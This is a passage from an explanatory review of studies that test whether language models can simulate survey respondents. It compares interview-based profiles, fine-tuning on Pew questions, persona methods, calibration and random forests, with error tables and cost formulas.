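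Richer profiles helped less with predicting how people react. In five experiments, the demographic simulation overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the best simulation still overstated them by a factor of 4.9. Three of the researchers, including Park, later co-founded a company that simulates human behaviour, so they have an interest in the method's success.

Adding other people's real answers to a prompt can make predicted reactions worse. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this on the 62-country climate data described earlier. When the prompts included answers from similar participants, errors for individuals fell slightly, but the models' estimates of how much each message would change people got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's average error in predicting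 the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

### Training a model on thousands of poll questions

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples, instead of giving it more information about each person. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used 3,229 questions from Pew surveys to create about 70,000 examples. Each consisted of a question, one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South, and the percentage of that group who gave each answer.

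Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real shares p and the model's probabilities q:

D = Σ p × log(p / q), summed over the possible answers

This measure penalises a model heavily for underestimating a minority. Suppose 70% of Republicans oppose a climate rule. Predicting 95% gives a divergence of 0.32, while predicting 45% gives 0.13, although both are off by 25 points. Training on this measure therefore directly discourages the model from exaggerating how closely people follow their party's line.

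Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys they had left out of the training data. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. Mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" is therefore a smaller error than mistaking it for "very unlikely". The table shows the results for Llama 2, a small Meta model from 2023.

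| Group | Before training | After training | Two samples of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.016 |
| Independents | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.016 |
| Republicans | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| Very liberal | 0.202 | 0.111 | 0.025 |
| Very conservative | 0.208 | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Aged 18 to 29 (not in the training data) | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.023 |

Training nearly eliminated the extra error for Republicans. The model also improved about as much for age groups, which had not appeared in training, as for the groups that had. The gains carried over to another organisation's survey, the General Social Survey, where the larger Llama 3's error on 133 questions fell from 0.160 with its best prompt to 0.096 after training. But the errors in the table are still four to six times as large as the differences between two samples of real people.

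More training examples would improve accuracy only slowly. A quarter of the examples produced about three-quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as many examples to get from 0.096 to 0.07. They also leave open whether the method works for combinations of traits, such as Black conservatives, or for opinions that change over time.

These models are old, and newer ones need less training to do well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* compares a model trained on European surveys, small enough to run on a laptop, with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which were given only a few examples in the prompt. On the kinds of surveys used in training, all three had a total variation distance of about 0.061 from the real answers. On new questions, which a pollster would most want to predict, the trained model was less accurate,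 with a distance of 0.047 compared with 0.037 and 0.033 for the Claude models.

Training also can't make up for having little information about a person. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5, on some participants' answers and tested it on others' answers to the same questions. Given interviews and survey answers, the model scored 75.2% after training, compared with 69.0% without it. Given demographic profiles instead, it scored 62.2% after training.

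### Brazilian voters who don't accept a whole party platform

In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether a trained model could predict when Brazilian voters depart from their own side. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals drawn from 67 in the platforms of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, on the left, and Jair Bolsonaro, on the right. The researchers trained six models on data from half the volunteers and used them to predict the others' choices from facts such as age, education, location and ideology.

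The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, one for each combination of model, voter's side and candidate's platform. When left-wing volunteers chose between a proposal from Lula's platform and one from outside it, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80%. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict.

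This is good evidence that the models learned more than the party line, but they may not have learned much about individuals. The same 67 proposals appeared in training and testing, so a model could do well by learning which ones were popular overall. Predictions for the whole group hardly depended on which personal facts the models received, which fits that explanation. Comparing the models with a rule that picks the proposal more popular among the training volunteers would have been a harder test. All six models also predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, even when the training data contained equal numbers from the groups being compared.

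Gudiño and colleagues then used the models' predictions to supplement small samples of volunteers. When they estimated each proposal's popularity from the real choices of only 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, the estimates explained about 30% of the variation in popularity among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With real choices from 25% of the volunteers, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

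### Why adding randomness fails

Researchers have tried to make simulated partisans' answers less uniform by raising the temperature setting, telling models to avoid stereotypes, and adding invented life stories. Bang and colleagues found that these changes weaken the excessive correlations between unrelated issues, but mostly by making each simulated person answer at random.

The effect follows from a standard formula. Call the correlation between people's first and second answers to the same question its reliability. If two questions are equally reliable and the noise in their answers is unrelated, then

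correlation between answers = correlation between lasting views × reliability

Suppose simulated people's lasting views on climate and taxes correlate at 0.4, while real people's answers correlate at 0.2. Adding enough noise to reduce the reliability of both simulated answers to 0.5 lowers their correlation to 0.2. The simulation then passes a test that compares the correlations between answers, even though the simulated people's lasting views still correlate at 0.4.

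The noise shows up when researchers ask the same question twice. With Qwen, the adjusted simulations were only 33% to 59% as reliable as real people who answered again ten days later. Real people switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases, while simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1%. A researcher who used the simulations to study persuasion would see about twice as much opinion change as there really is.

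### Giving simulated partisans lasting differences

Bang and colleagues' alternative, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each simulated person a set of lasting departures from their party. It works in five steps:

1. The program randomly assigns each person a level of political engagement: high for 25% of people, medium for 35% and low for 40%. The profile of someone with low engagement includes the sentence "You rarely follow politics."
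2. It randomly rates six values, such as tradition, security and personal success, as not very, somewhat or very important to the person. Since these values cut across parties, they can link a person's opinions without following the party line.
3. For each issue, it decides whether the person is more liberal or more conservative than others who share their politics. Following Converse's account of the public, less engaged people depart more often. Highly engaged people never do, those with medium engagement do on 52% of issues, and those with low engagement do on 81%.
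4. It sharpens the model's answers so that people repeat themselves. Each probability p becomes p^(1/0.15), and the program rescales the results to add up to 1. A 60% chance of one answer and a 40% chance of another become 94% and 6%.
5. It calibrates the answers, adjusting them to match real toplines or each party's real results.

One profile describes a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative on climate change than most people who share his politics, noticeably more liberal on regulating banks, and noticeably more conservative on taxes.

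The last step adjusts everyone in a party in the same way. If 95% of simulated Republicans oppose a climate rule and the real figure is 70%, it multiplies each simulated Republican's probability of opposing the rule by 70/95, or about 0.74, and moves the rest to support. This corrects the party's total and keeps its members in the same order, from most to least likely to oppose the rule. But if all simulated Republicans had started out nearly certain to oppose it, each would now have about a one-in-four chance of supporting it and would often give a different answer when asked again. Calibration therefore works well only if the simulated people already differ from one another.

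### How much the new personas helped

Bang and colleagues compared the methods after adjusting each one to 90% of real people's reliability, so that no method could score better by adding noise. The table shows the overall difference between simulated and real correlations among the questions, so lower numbers are better.

| Model and survey | Best other method | Latent-Predisposition Personas | Two samples of real people |
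|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, survey with climate questions | 2.15 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.36 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, survey with climate questions | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Gemma, federal spending | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The new personas had the lowest error every time, though their lead in the last row could be due to chance. They removed between 18% and 66% of the error left after allowing for sampling. They were about as consistent as real people, and with Qwen they changed sides in 7.4% of cases.

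Lasting differences seem to matter more than how the language model handles them, at least for Qwen. When the researchers left Qwen's profiles unchanged and shifted its answers by the same random departures, the error on the survey with climate questions was 1.74, close to the 1.65 in the table. The same method gave 2.46 for Gemma, so having Gemma turn the departures into coherent answers did help. Adding irrelevant facts such as hobbies did not produce the improvement.

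These results used each party's real percentages for calibration, so the simulated party gaps were right by design. With only the overall percentages, the method overcorrected on two surveys, shrinking the party gaps to 65% to 83% of their real size. On the survey with climate questions, the gaps were 12% to 15% too wide. The method also works only for issues named in the profile. When the profiles left out veterans' care and taxes, opinions on those two subjects were as closely tied to other opinions as before.

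The new personas had mixed results with GPT-6.1-Sol, the closed frontier model. With toplines alone, its error was 2.47 with the new personas and 3.91 with the best alternative. When party results were added, its error was higher with the new personas than with the alternative, at 2.22 compared with 1.91. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure to every question on an issue, so a persona described as more conservative on climate gave more conservative answers to all the climate questions. As a result, its answers to questions on the same issue were about twice as correlated as real people's. Its answers were already at least as consistent as people's, so the problem of noisy answers applies only to the two open models.

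Simulated people still reacted to news-style messages several times as strongly as real people. The new personas reduced Qwen's reaction from 0.64 standard deviations to between 0.39 and 0.48, and Gemma's from 0.45 to 0.31 before calibration.

None of this helps predict individuals. The program assigns unusual views at random, so it can match the number of Republicans who hold an unusual view on climate, but it can't identify which ones hold it.

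### Random forests given the same survey

In Germany and Taiwan, statistical methods fitted to a survey predicted individuals better than language models did. *Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025) made the same comparison for Americans, using ten questions from the 2020 election study. Miranda and Balbi trained random forests on two-thirds of the respondents and tested them on the rest. They gave Gemma 3, a small Google model from 2025, the same facts about each person but did not train it on the survey.

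When each method used the facts that suited it best, the forests were about as good as Gemma at predicting individuals, and better on gun regulation. Gemma came closer to the overall percentages on six of the ten questions. On the climate question, Gemma's F1 score was 0.59 when it picked three facts about each person, and 0.70 when the profile contained all the available political, moral and social attitudes.

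Gemma's advantage on overall percentages probably comes from how Miranda and Balbi used the forests. They appear to have counted only each person's most likely answer. Averaging the forests' probabilities instead should have brought the totals close to the real ones.

Park and colleagues ran a similar test with decision trees that had people's demographics and their answers to all the other survey questions. The trees were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 69.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with roughly the same information. Claude matched the trees only when it also had the interviews. But the trees, unlike Claude, had learned from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. A language model can also handle new questions and use information in people's own words, which the trees cannot. Once a survey has asked a few hundred people, a random forest or regression is a cheap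 alternative that a pollster should try first.

### What each method needs from real people

| Method | Data from real people | Where it could save money |
|---|---|---|
| Interview-based profiles | A long interview or survey with everyone simulated | Predicting the same people's answers to many further questions |
| Training on surveys | Thousands of past questions, with results by group | Choosing and testing questions before a survey |
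| Latent-Predisposition Personas | Toplines for every question, and preferably party results | Planning a survey or testing an analysis |
| Random forest or regression | Several hundred people's answers to the question itself | Filling in answers for people who weren't asked it |

Calibration requires knowing how many Republicans support a climate policy, among other inputs, so it can't be used to find that number for a new policy. It also can't correct predictions for small groups, such as Black Republicans, unless researchers have surveyed enough of them.

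Interviews are expensive, so they pay off only if researchers use the profiles many times. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. Such profiles can still reduce the cost of later surveys. A pollster could simulate everyone's answer to a new question, ask a random sample of n of the same people, and use the differences to correct the simulated average. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of r and a standard deviation of σ among the real answers, the variance of the best corrected estimate is about

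σ² × (1 − r²) / n

Without the simulation, the variance would be σ² / n. A correlation of 0.3 between simulated and real answers would reduce the number of new interviews needed by only 9%, while 0.6 would reduce it by 36%. Park and colleagues' best simulation had an estimated correlation of 0.64 on questions with ordered options, which suggests a reduction of at most about 40%. This approach still requires interviewing people, but their answers correct the model's bias.

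*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly in Pew's tests, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Pew's policy is that only real people answer its surveys, according to *How Pew Research Center is* (Deane, 2026).

Even very detailed profiles go out of date. Park and colleagues' participants gave their interviews before the 2024 election. Researchers would have to ask them again to find out who has changed their mind since.
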